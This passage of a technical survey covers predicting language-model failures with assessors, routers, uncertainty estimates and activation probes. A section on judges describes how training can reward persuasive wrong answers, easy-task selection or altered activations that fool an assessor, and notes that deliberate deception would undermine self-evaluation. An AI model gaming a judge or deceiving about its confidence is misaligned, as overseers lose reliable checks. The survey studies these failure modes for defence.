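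| two answers to one prompt | how good the answers to that prompt are overall | reward model |
| two prompts for one model | how good the model is overall | V0's ranking loss |
| two models on one prompt | how hard the prompt is for both | RouteLLM |

Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which compares V0's probabilities with the actual results and restores the missing level.

Forecasts from the prompt alone can be far off on unfamiliar prompts, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, correct them with a few sampled answers. The estimate is w times the average of the samples plus 1 − w times V0's forecast. The weight w depends on how far the two disagree, beyond what chance would explain. With rewards of −1 and 1 and k samples, it is

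w = D/(D + 1/k), where D = max(0, (sample average − forecast)² − 1/k).

Suppose V0 forecasts a 60% chance of success, which is an expected reward of 0.2. If two of four sampled answers are right, the sample average is 0, D is 0, and the forecast stays at 60%. If all four are wrong, D is 1.19, w is 0.83, and the estimated chance of success falls to about 10%. The reported improvements over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks exceed 10%. These results support combining the forecast with the sample average in training, but they don't measure how accurate the forecasts are.

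### Forecasting the judge's verdict

Anyone who has a judge can train a predictor of its verdicts and use it before the model has answered. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, did this to decide how many attempts each prompt deserves. If one attempt succeeds with probability λ, the chance of at least one success in b attempts is 1 − (1 − λ)ᵇ, and attempt number b adds

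λ(1 − λ)ᵇ⁻¹.

For a prompt with λ = 0.5, the third attempt adds 0.125 and the fourth adds 0.0625. For a prompt with λ = 0.1, the first attempt adds 0.1, so the best plan is to make three attempts at the easier prompt before starting on the harder one.

To estimate λ for mathematics problems, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each training problem and fine-tuned the language model to predict the share that were right. For programming, they trained a small network on the model's activations. The predictors correctly classified problems as easier or harder than the median 84% of the time in mathematics and 74% in programming. With an average of eight or more attempts per mathematics problem, the method matched the success rate of equal allocation while using 25–50% less computation.

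In programming, the basic version did worse than equal allocation when the budget was large. The model never solved half of the problems, and forecasting a 1% chance of success for them instead of 0% was enough to waste many attempts. At that forecast (λ = 0.01), the fiftieth attempt still appears to add 0.006 to the chance of solving the problem, more than the eighth attempt at a problem where each attempt has an even chance of success. Grouping problems with similar forecasts and giving each group one budget fixed this.

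The savings in mathematics also assume a perfect verifier, which finds a right answer whenever the attempts include one. For ordinary chat, Damani and colleagues had no correctness labels and predicted a reward model's scores instead. The savings were at most 10% on the full set of prompts. A predictor trained on such scores forecasts the reward model's judgments, including its mistakes.

Zooter, the router in *Routing to the Expert*, is trained on a reward model's scores too. Lu, Yuan and colleagues had six language models answer about 48,000 prompts, scored the answers, and converted the six rewards for each prompt into shares that add up to 1:

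share of model m = exp(r(m)) / Σ exp(r), summed over the six models.

They then trained a small model to predict the shares from the prompt. Any b(i) cancels in this formula. This suits a reward model whose level is arbitrary, but it also means that Zooter can't indicate that all six models will fail. Tryage, another router from 2023, keeps that information because it predicts each model's loss separately.

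Zooter, which chooses among six models, came first on 44% of 26 sets of test questions, most of them graded by GPT-4. On three benchmarks with definite right answers, it averaged 34.2, while WizardLM, one of the six, scored 44.2 alone. A perfect choice among the six would have scored 75.3, and even reward models that read all six answers before choosing reached only 40.1 at best. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the reward models' judgments, although *Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routers, attributes it to the weakness of the available models. Three years after Zooter, V0 learned from whether answers were correct, and it both allocated attempts and chose models.

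### When a model learns to please the judge

A judge's errors matter more when more answers are searched for a high score. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a prompt are right, and a verifier scores them 0.9. Another 39% are plainly wrong and score 0.3, and the last 1% are wrong but persuasive and score 0.99. The verifier has an excellent AUROC of 0.975 on randomly chosen answers. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers raises accuracy from 60% to 94%, but picking from 100 lowers it to 37%, because the 100 probably include a persuasive wrong answer. Training a model to maximise the score has a similar effect, usually called over-optimisation (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2023).

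The top reward model preferred a wrong answer on about 15% of the prompts in RewardBench 2's factuality domain, where many of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors. A reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may also train a language model poorly. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with PPO on 17 reward models, the results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different model family or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

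Pacchiardi and colleagues do not let assessors read answers in their benchmark. They compare the danger to that of training on human approval, which can make a model's answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

If an assessor's forecast were used as the training reward, persuasive answers couldn't raise it, but good answers couldn't either, because the forecast depends only on the prompt. If it is 0.7, every answer to that prompt gets a reward of 0.7, the expected reward is also 0.7, and every advantage is 0. The b(i) term drops out of the Bradley-Terry loss for the same reason. The forecast is safer as a baseline that training subtracts from the reward. If it is fixed before the model answers, an error in it adds noise but doesn't favour wrong answers on average.

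The protection also has gaps. An agent that chooses its own tasks could get a high forecast by choosing easy ones. If the assessor reads activations, training could change the activations without improving the answers. And an assessor trained on a judge's verdicts inherits the judge's errors, even though it never sees an answer. It may be better to use assessors to flag prompts that tend to produce convincing but invalid answers, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest. The assessor's training labels would then have to come from a source more reliable than the judge.

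Developers might also want to train a model to be more predictable, but the obvious reward, minus the squared difference between forecast and outcome, can favour failure. At a forecast of 0.3, success gets a reward of −0.49 and failure gets −0.09. Zhou and colleagues propose penalising errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones. One way to do this would be to penalise only failures, with a penalty equal to the forecast. The penalty for failure would then be 0.9 on a prompt with a forecast of 0.9 and 0.3 on one with a forecast of 0.3, and success would always get the higher reward. But something still has to decide whether each answer is a failure, and if that is a learned judge, the model can again gain by giving wrong answers that the judge accepts.

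## Uncertainty estimates from the model itself

Uncertainty quantification looks for signs of failure in a language model's own answers and computations. The main argument for it is that the model already computes a probability for every token it writes, based on the prompt, the text so far and everything it learned in training. Assessors and verifiers are extra models that someone has to train, and an outside predictor has to infer how the language model will handle a prompt from results on other prompts. The data-wrangling study gives this argument some support, because GPT-3's own confidence predicted its results better than the assessor did.

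The main methods differ in how much the model has to do before they can produce an estimate.

| Method | What it needs | Learns from test results |
|---|---|---|
| Token and sequence probabilities | one answer | no |
| Stated confidence | the prompt, with or without an answer | usually not |
| P(True) | one answer, preferably with others for comparison | from a few examples in the prompt |
| P(IK) | the prompt | yes |
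| Semantic entropy | several answers | no |

### Token and sequence probabilities

The log-probability of a whole answer o is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt i and the tokens before it:

log P(o | i) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens, i).

Long answers get a low total probability even when every token is likely. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Many methods therefore divide the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the number of tokens. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. The assumption can fail, for instance in a trivia quiz where the reference answers are short.

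A low probability may also mean only that the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, it names Paris nine times in ten, though neither wording has a probability above 0.5. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

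### Asking the model

Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked, so it is available even for commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares prompts that request a single score, two candidate answers with a probability each, or a list of candidates with probabilities that add up to 1. In the last version, any probability given to the alternatives lowers the probability of the top answer. Each request can come before the model answers (anticipative) or after (reactive).

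P(True) is in effect a verifier made by prompting, and it uses a token probability instead of a number the model writes. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, showed it to the same model, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability of A as the estimate. Without examples in the prompt, most estimates were close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further on short-answer tasks, but helped less on programming and mathematics problems.

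P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly, made without seeing a proposed answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them. If 20 were right, the training set contained that question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added a small output layer to the language model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict the label from the question. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions. P(IK) also changed with other information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

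P(IK) is an assessor built from the subject model, because it learns from test results and estimates p(v = 1 | i, s) before the subject answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues list it among earlier assessors. It takes more compute than a random forest because a network as large as the subject has to process each prompt.

Building the predictor from the subject model could help because the predictor then has the same gaps in its knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of 12 billion parameters, A and B, trained on different text. A predictor built from B predicted B's results with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for one built from A and trained on the same results. For A's results, both starting points gave 0.863. On questions that only one model got right, that model's average P(IK) was just five to seven percentage points higher than the other's. The predictors probably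 learned mostly which questions are hard for both models.

### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and then answer KRAS G12D on the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

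Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how much the meaning varies between samples. The first step is to sample several answers. The next is to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and computes

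SE = −Σ P(c | i) ln P(c | i), summed over the groups.

Semantic entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over both wordings and meanings. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the semantic entropy falls to 0.33, while the entropy over wordings stays at 0.94. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group as P(c | i), so it doesn't need token probabilities.

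Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the model's hidden states. The regression was trained on only 400 labelled questions from each dataset, so the result doesn't show how well a supervised predictor could do with more training data.

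Grouping errors can cause false alarms. When some answers gave a broadcaster's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although the model had the date right. Longer texts also need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

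Sampling still does better in more recent comparisons when the aim is to rank answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models that process images as well as text. On open-ended questions with long answers, semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of about 0.7 for several of the models, compared with about 0.58 for stated confidence. It took six times as much computation as a single answer, and eleven times as much with ten samples. P(True) was the best of the methods that needed little computation.

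### Uncertainty is not the probability of failure

Semantic entropy doesn't use the correct answer, so it can't distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake. Ten samples might turn out as follows:

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Share of samples that are right |
|---|---|---|
| all share one right meaning | 0 | 100% |
| all share one wrong meaning | 0 | 0% |
| eight share one wrong meaning, two share another | 0.50 | 0% |
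| five each for two acceptable answers | 0.69 | 100% |

The last case has the highest entropy, although nothing is wrong. An extreme example, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, is asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random is right about three times in four, yet its entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6, the highest possible for a hundred answers.

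Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy can't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. They infer from the method's high AUROC that arbitrary errors were a large part of the mistakes in their experiments. That inference concerns models from 2023 answering short factual questions. If a model made fewer arbitrary errors, consistent ones would make up more of the total, and semantic entropy would miss a larger share of its failures.

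### From uncertainty to a forecast

An uncertainty score can rank answers well and still be unusable as a probability. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy for a one-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45. ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed success rate in each bin, after forecasts are sorted into bins. An average gap of 45 percentage points makes the scores useless for Chow's rule.

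Recalibration on labelled results can convert the entropy into an estimated probability of success. If the model got 90% of held-out questions right when the entropy was below 0.2, a calibrator forecasts 0.9 for new questions in that range. The forecast depends only on the entropy, so a question on which all ten samples make the same mistake also gets 0.9.

The calibrator needs more information to do better. Among questions with low entropy, the model might get 97% right in geography and 60% in chemistry, and a calibrator that also receives the subject can separate the two. Adding token probabilities, prompt length and the model's hidden states, then training the whole predictor on past successes and failures, is supervised uncertainty quantification. The resulting predictor is also an assessor with internal features, because both methods estimate p(v = 1 | i, s) from the same training data.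 The logistic regression in the study by Farquhar and colleagues fits either description. The two differ only if assessors are defined to exclude internal features, or if the predictor uses the model's answers, which makes it reactive.

### Objections to self-estimates

Zhou and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that independent predictors are generally more versatile. One reason is that someone has to run the model to obtain its confidence. This objection is strongest against sampling. In the office example, each run costs 0.5, so an answer with ten extra samples costs 5.5, while rejecting the question and giving it to the clerk straight away costs 2. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation if the office wants the answer anyway, and P(IK) requires only processing the prompt.

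Zhou and colleagues also object that a model can draw only on data it has been exposed to, while an assessor can draw on the results of many systems. A calibrator could take other models' results as input too, but adding them means accepting that the model's own signals are not enough.

The objection that uncertainty estimates concern only tokens or single actions applies to raw token probabilities, but not to semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning, or to P(True) and P(IK), which concern whether an answer is right. The objection matters more for agents, because an agent can assign a high probability to every next action and still be working towards the wrong goal. An equivalent of P(IK) could learn to predict whether the whole task will succeed, but its training data would have to come from many complete runs.

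The last objection is that a model trained both to perform well and to report its own chances may sacrifice one for the other. Whether this happens depends on the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and training subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the model succeeds with probability p, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is

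p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so better answers and more accurate confidence both increase the reward.

Recent experiments suggest that the two goals are compatible in practice. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after reasoning. The trained model gave low confidence to most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning accuracy did not fall. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies an obstacle to such training. A reasoning model that initially gives nearly the same high confidence every time rarely produces other values, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. Training the model to use a wider range of values before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

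These results don't cover a model that has learned to mislead its users. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate deception would undermine self-evaluation. Zhou and colleagues see a related danger in training on user feedback, which can reward a model for overstating its confidence if users prefer confident answers. An external assessor avoids this problem because the subject model doesn't contribute to the forecast.

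### What preference training did to calibration

The early evidence for good calibration came mostly from models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model they had fine-tuned with human preferences to be helpful and harmless, and found that its probabilities were badly calibrated. They expected this because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the outputs that receive the most reward.

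Raising the temperature easily repaired most of the damage. A temperature of T replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T), which evens out the distribution when T is above 1. At T = 2.5, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. This one setting largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations, which suggests that preference training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that a change of temperature can't undo.

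Zhou and colleagues and Pacchiardi and colleagues count this history against self-estimates. But that history dates from 2022 and 2023 and mainly concerns token probabilities. Evaluations of the latest commercial models mostly test stated confidence, so they can't show whether the earlier damage persists.

### Stated confidence in 2025 and 2026

Recent results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some of these could be answered only by someone who was present, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst, at 0.367.

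Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. The paper treats this as a sign of poor calibration, but even perfectly calibrated forecasts can do worse than 0.1875, as Model A's did in the example of ten prompts, where they scored 0.21. Flash-Lite's result is poor because always stating 50% would have given it a better score, 0.25.

A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but had a higher skill score than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at about 0.5 compared with 0.28. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so always stating 82.7% confidence would have scored 0.143, and its skill score is measured against that baseline. (The paper gives the volunteer's accuracy as 70.5%, but the results by category average 66%. The volunteer's skill score is about the same with either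 figure.) The volunteer made more mistakes than Gemini but was better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. One person and 200 questions are too few to say much about people in general.

Other tests show overconfidence in some leading models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers on clean inputs with a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Since nearly all its answers fell in this range, a user with a threshold of 90% would have accepted almost everything, and about one in six accepted answers would have been wrong. Recalibration could lower the average confidence to 83%, but it couldn't show which answers to reject. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated on clean inputs.

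On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. An average can hide large differences between confidence levels. GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at its highest confidence level, so that level would have been a usable filter. At its worst-calibrated level the error was 0.5, which is too large for that level to be useful.

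*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that a model's confidence estimates are often, but not always, better after it has answered than before. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. More information can't make the best possible forecast worse, but the paper suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. On trivia questions, calibration errors were smaller and changed less.

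### Long answers

One confidence score for a long answer doesn't show where the mistakes are. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built SALT, a benchmark of tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output. Each item in an answer, such as a number in a matrix, can therefore be checked by simple comparison with the correct one, without a human or a language model as judge. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

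Measures based on token probabilities beat stated confidence in both calibration and ranking. The sum of the log-probabilities ranked items best, while the highest token probability was slightly ahead on calibration. Even these measures were poor at finding errors within a single answer, where many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Results pooled over all answers can look better because items from easy prompts tend to get higher confidence than items from hard ones, but this doesn't help a user decide which numbers to check in a single matrix.

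Amit and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions of the same size and architecture that had learned to reason at length. Relative to the ordinary models, reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2% and improved the ECE by 60.8%, but lowered the AUROC by 23.3%. Based on a statistical analysis, they attribute the better calibration to the higher accuracy. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 35 points if it is right 60% of the time, but only 5 points if it is right 90% of the time, even though it is no better at spotting its mistakes.

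Recalibration involved a similar trade-off. Sorting the scores into bins and replacing each score with the success rate in its bin gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, because every item in a bin gets the same forecast.

Mistakes also led to further mistakes. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, the researchers introduced errors into partly finished DNA sequences, where each letter has a fixed counterpart and doesn't depend on the others. This made the next letter more likely to be wrong. A forecast from the prompt alone has to average over answers that go wrong early and answers that don't, but a method that follows the answer as the model writes it could raise its estimate of failure once it detects a mistake.

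## Whether signals inside the model beat an outside view

A language model computes activations from the prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations and the model's past results, can therefore forecast failure as early as an assessor that reads only the prompt. Researchers disagree about which of the two has more useful information. Some think the activations contain information about the coming failure that the assessor can't get from the prompt and past results. Others think a probe mostly detects how hard the question is, which a good assessor can also estimate.

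In principle, anyone with a copy of the model could recompute its activations from the prompt. An assessor without a copy has to learn an approximation from test results, and the practical question is how good that approximation can be.

### Beating a model's own estimate of its error

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, consider a model that gives a probability f that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The truth y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the loss is the squared error, (y − f)². If f is the true probability, the expected loss is

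f(1 − f).

The model's own estimate of its loss is f(1 − f), which needs no extra training. A loss predictor is a second model that learns to estimate the same loss. Its advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of f(1 − f).

Whether a loss predictor can have an advantage depends on multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many groups of questions, which may overlap. Formally, let c be a function that gives each question a weight between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value of

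|E[(y − f)·c]|

over all the functions c in a chosen class.

Suppose a model gives a probability of f = 0.8 that the answer is yes to each of 100 geography questions and 100 chemistry questions. The answer is yes for 95 of the geography questions and 65 of the chemistry questions. The total is 160 out of 200, so the model is calibrated overall, but it is off by 0.15 within each subject. Its own estimate of its loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on every question. The actual average is 0.07 in geography and 0.25 in chemistry, and a loss predictor that predicts those two averages has an advantage of 0.09² = 0.0081. The same information can be used to improve the model, since changing f to 0.95 in geography and 0.65 in chemistry lowers its average loss from 0.16 to about 0.14.

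Gollakota and colleagues prove that the two always go together:

½ × (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage).

For the squared error, each c is the difference between a loss predictor's estimate and f(1 − f), multiplied by 1 − 2f. The right-hand side allows a slightly larger family of loss predictors than the left. In the example, the multicalibration error is 0.0081, which lies between 0.004 and 0.09. At f = 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whichever answer is right, so a loss predictor cannot improve on f(1 − f) there, however badly calibrated the model is.

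The theorem also covers loss predictors that use the model's activations. If a probe beats the model's own estimate, the activations contain information that the model's output doesn't use, and someone could use the probe to improve the output. Activations are computed from the input, so they only save the loss predictor some computation, and this benefit shrinks as the predictor becomes more powerful. An outside source, however, can provide facts that the input lacks, such as a doctor's notes on a patient whose X-ray the model is interpreting.

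In tests on two sets of banking data, loss predictors had the largest advantage over poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes classifiers. They had almost no advantage over logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were already well calibrated. The theorem applies most directly to classifiers like these, because a language model that writes free text gives no single probability that its answer is right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the result for the case where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

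### Information the output doesn't use

Language models seem to leave usable information in their activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one set of probes on the activations to identify the right option and another to predict the model's choice. The first set was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. The second often matched the model's choice more than 90% of the time, so the activations contained both signals even where the two signals disagreed.

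Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, used such a signal to correct a model's predictions of decisions in Indian court cases. Their detector reads the activations at the first token of the answer and flags likely errors. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right in 54.84% of cases. Reversing the answers the detector flagged raised this to 74.85%.

In a task with two possible answers, though, a detector of wrong answers also predicts the right one. This detector was trained on about 3,000 labelled cases, while the Llama model had no such training. The comparison is between the model alone and the model with various detectors. A classifier trained on the text of the same cases might have done just as well. If so, the gain would come from the labels and not from anything special about the activations.

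### Probes before the answer

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) ran a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and it solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt. A probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted these results with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

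The probe itself might have relied on prompt length. To check, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, subtracted the fitted part and retrained the probe. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. This is good evidence that the probe uses more than length, but the correction does not remove other features of the wording, such as whether a task mentions graphs or asks for a simple count.

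*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) includes a somewhat stronger baseline that uses weighted word counts. It compares this baseline and prompt length with probes trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. The model succeeds in mathematics if the most common of its five answers is right, and in programming if at least one of five attempts works.

| Subject model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, word counts | AUROC, prompt length |
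|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

On the programming tasks, which also come from LiveCodeBench, a predictor based on counts of individual words closes most of the gap between prompt length and the probe. For the DeepSeek model, it slightly outperforms the probe. The models and the measure of success differ from Di Cicco's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they make it likely that much of the lead of 0.881 over 0.657 would disappear against a predictor that used the words in the prompt.

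The evidence that probes get worse as a model reasons for longer is mixed. The paper concludes that they do, because the probe's average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B over three sets of problems falls from 0.78 to 0.64. Most of that fall comes from a set of 30 competition problems. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC of 0.375 there depends on how the probe ranked two failures. On the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark, the probe did about equally well at low and high effort (0.85 and 0.86). It did get worse on two other large sets, including one of nearly 3,000 school competition problems, where it fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The paper also reports that a small neural network recovers much of the loss, with an average of 0.76, but this also depends on the two failures. On the other two sets in the average, the network did worse than the ordinary probe.

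The school competition problems come with difficulty scores based on students' results, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could check whether probes only measure how hard a problem is for people. Probes trained to predict these scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with them, while probes trained to predict the model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64 with that rate. But a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results still predicted its failures better than the students' scores did at every level of reasoning effort. This suggests that the probes measure something other than difficulty for people, though it could still be difficulty for language models in general.

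### Routing with probes

Routing is a tougher test of whether probes detect anything specific to a model, because a router needs forecasts that differ between models on the same prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. The router picks the option with the highest forecast after subtracting a penalty for cost. Every candidate model has to process the prompt before the router can choose.

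On MATH, the router matched the accuracy of the best single option, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, at about 70% lower cost. It solved 92.1% of problems for $12.56, compared with 92.0% for $40.00. Always using medium effort solved 91.4% for $11.78, so the router gained 0.7 percentage points over that for about 80 cents more. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the router had no advantage over always using the cheap Qwen model.

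When cost was ignored, the router reached 93.1% on MATH, 1.1 points above the best single option. Perfect routing would have reached 95.7%. A predictor that learned only which problems are hard for all the options couldn't produce this gain, because it would send every problem to the same one. The probes must therefore have picked up some differences between the options, but the router achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. A router based on text embeddings sent 94% of the problems to the most expensive option and scored 92.0%.

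### Probes that follow the answer

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built Gnosis, a reactive predictor with about 5 million parameters. It takes the final-layer activations and the attention maps for the whole prompt and answer, and compresses each into a fixed number of values. Attention maps record how much weight the model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next one. A small network turns these values into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained Gnosis on each subject model's answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions.

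On trivia questions, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89 across four subject models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the answers as a judge, scored 0.74 to 0.90, and a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.67 to 0.84. Gemini did better than Gnosis on the smallest model's trivia answers and on GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics, where Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Gnosis judged an answer of up to 24,000 tokens in 25 milliseconds, about a hundredth of the time the reward model took.

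These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the activations, because Gnosis was also trained on thousands of the subject's own results and the two judges were trained on none. The reward model was also at a disadvantage because this AUROC compares answers across different prompts, which its preference training didn't cover. A fairer comparison would use a verifier that reads only the text and is trained on the same labelled answers.

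A more useful comparison is between Gnosis and a probe on the final answer token alone. For the smallest model, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 in mathematics and 0.87 on trivia, while the probe had 0.86 and 0.71. This suggests that useful signals are spread across the answer. Gnosis also performed nearly as well after seeing 40% of an answer as after seeing all of it, so a user could stop a failing run early.

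Another experiment casts doubt on whether a model's own activations are especially useful for judging its answers. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it to judge the answers of larger models in the same family. For the model with 4 billion parameters, it scored 0.93 in mathematics and 0.86 on trivia, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for a version trained on that model itself. Activations differ in size across these models, so the small model presumably had to process the larger model's answers and supply its own activations. If so, Gnosis judged the larger model from the outside and scored only 0.03 lower in each subject than the version trained on that model.

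### Stronger outside predictors

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with a proper assessor. Each probe is the line between the model's average activations on questions it got right and its average activations on questions it got wrong. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that line. The assessor is a logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings of the questions. Both methods learned from the same model's results on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions.

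| Subject model | TriviaQA, assessor | TriviaQA, probe | Cities, assessor | Cities, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.879 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.880 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.840 |

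On new TriviaQA questions, the assessor had a higher AUROC than the probe for five of the six models. The probe was deliberately simple, so a better one might have closed the gap. On four question sets from outside TriviaQA, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. These sets covered birth years, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic and which country a city is in, and the probe was ahead for every model on the city questions. Neither method did much better than chance on GSM8K word problems.

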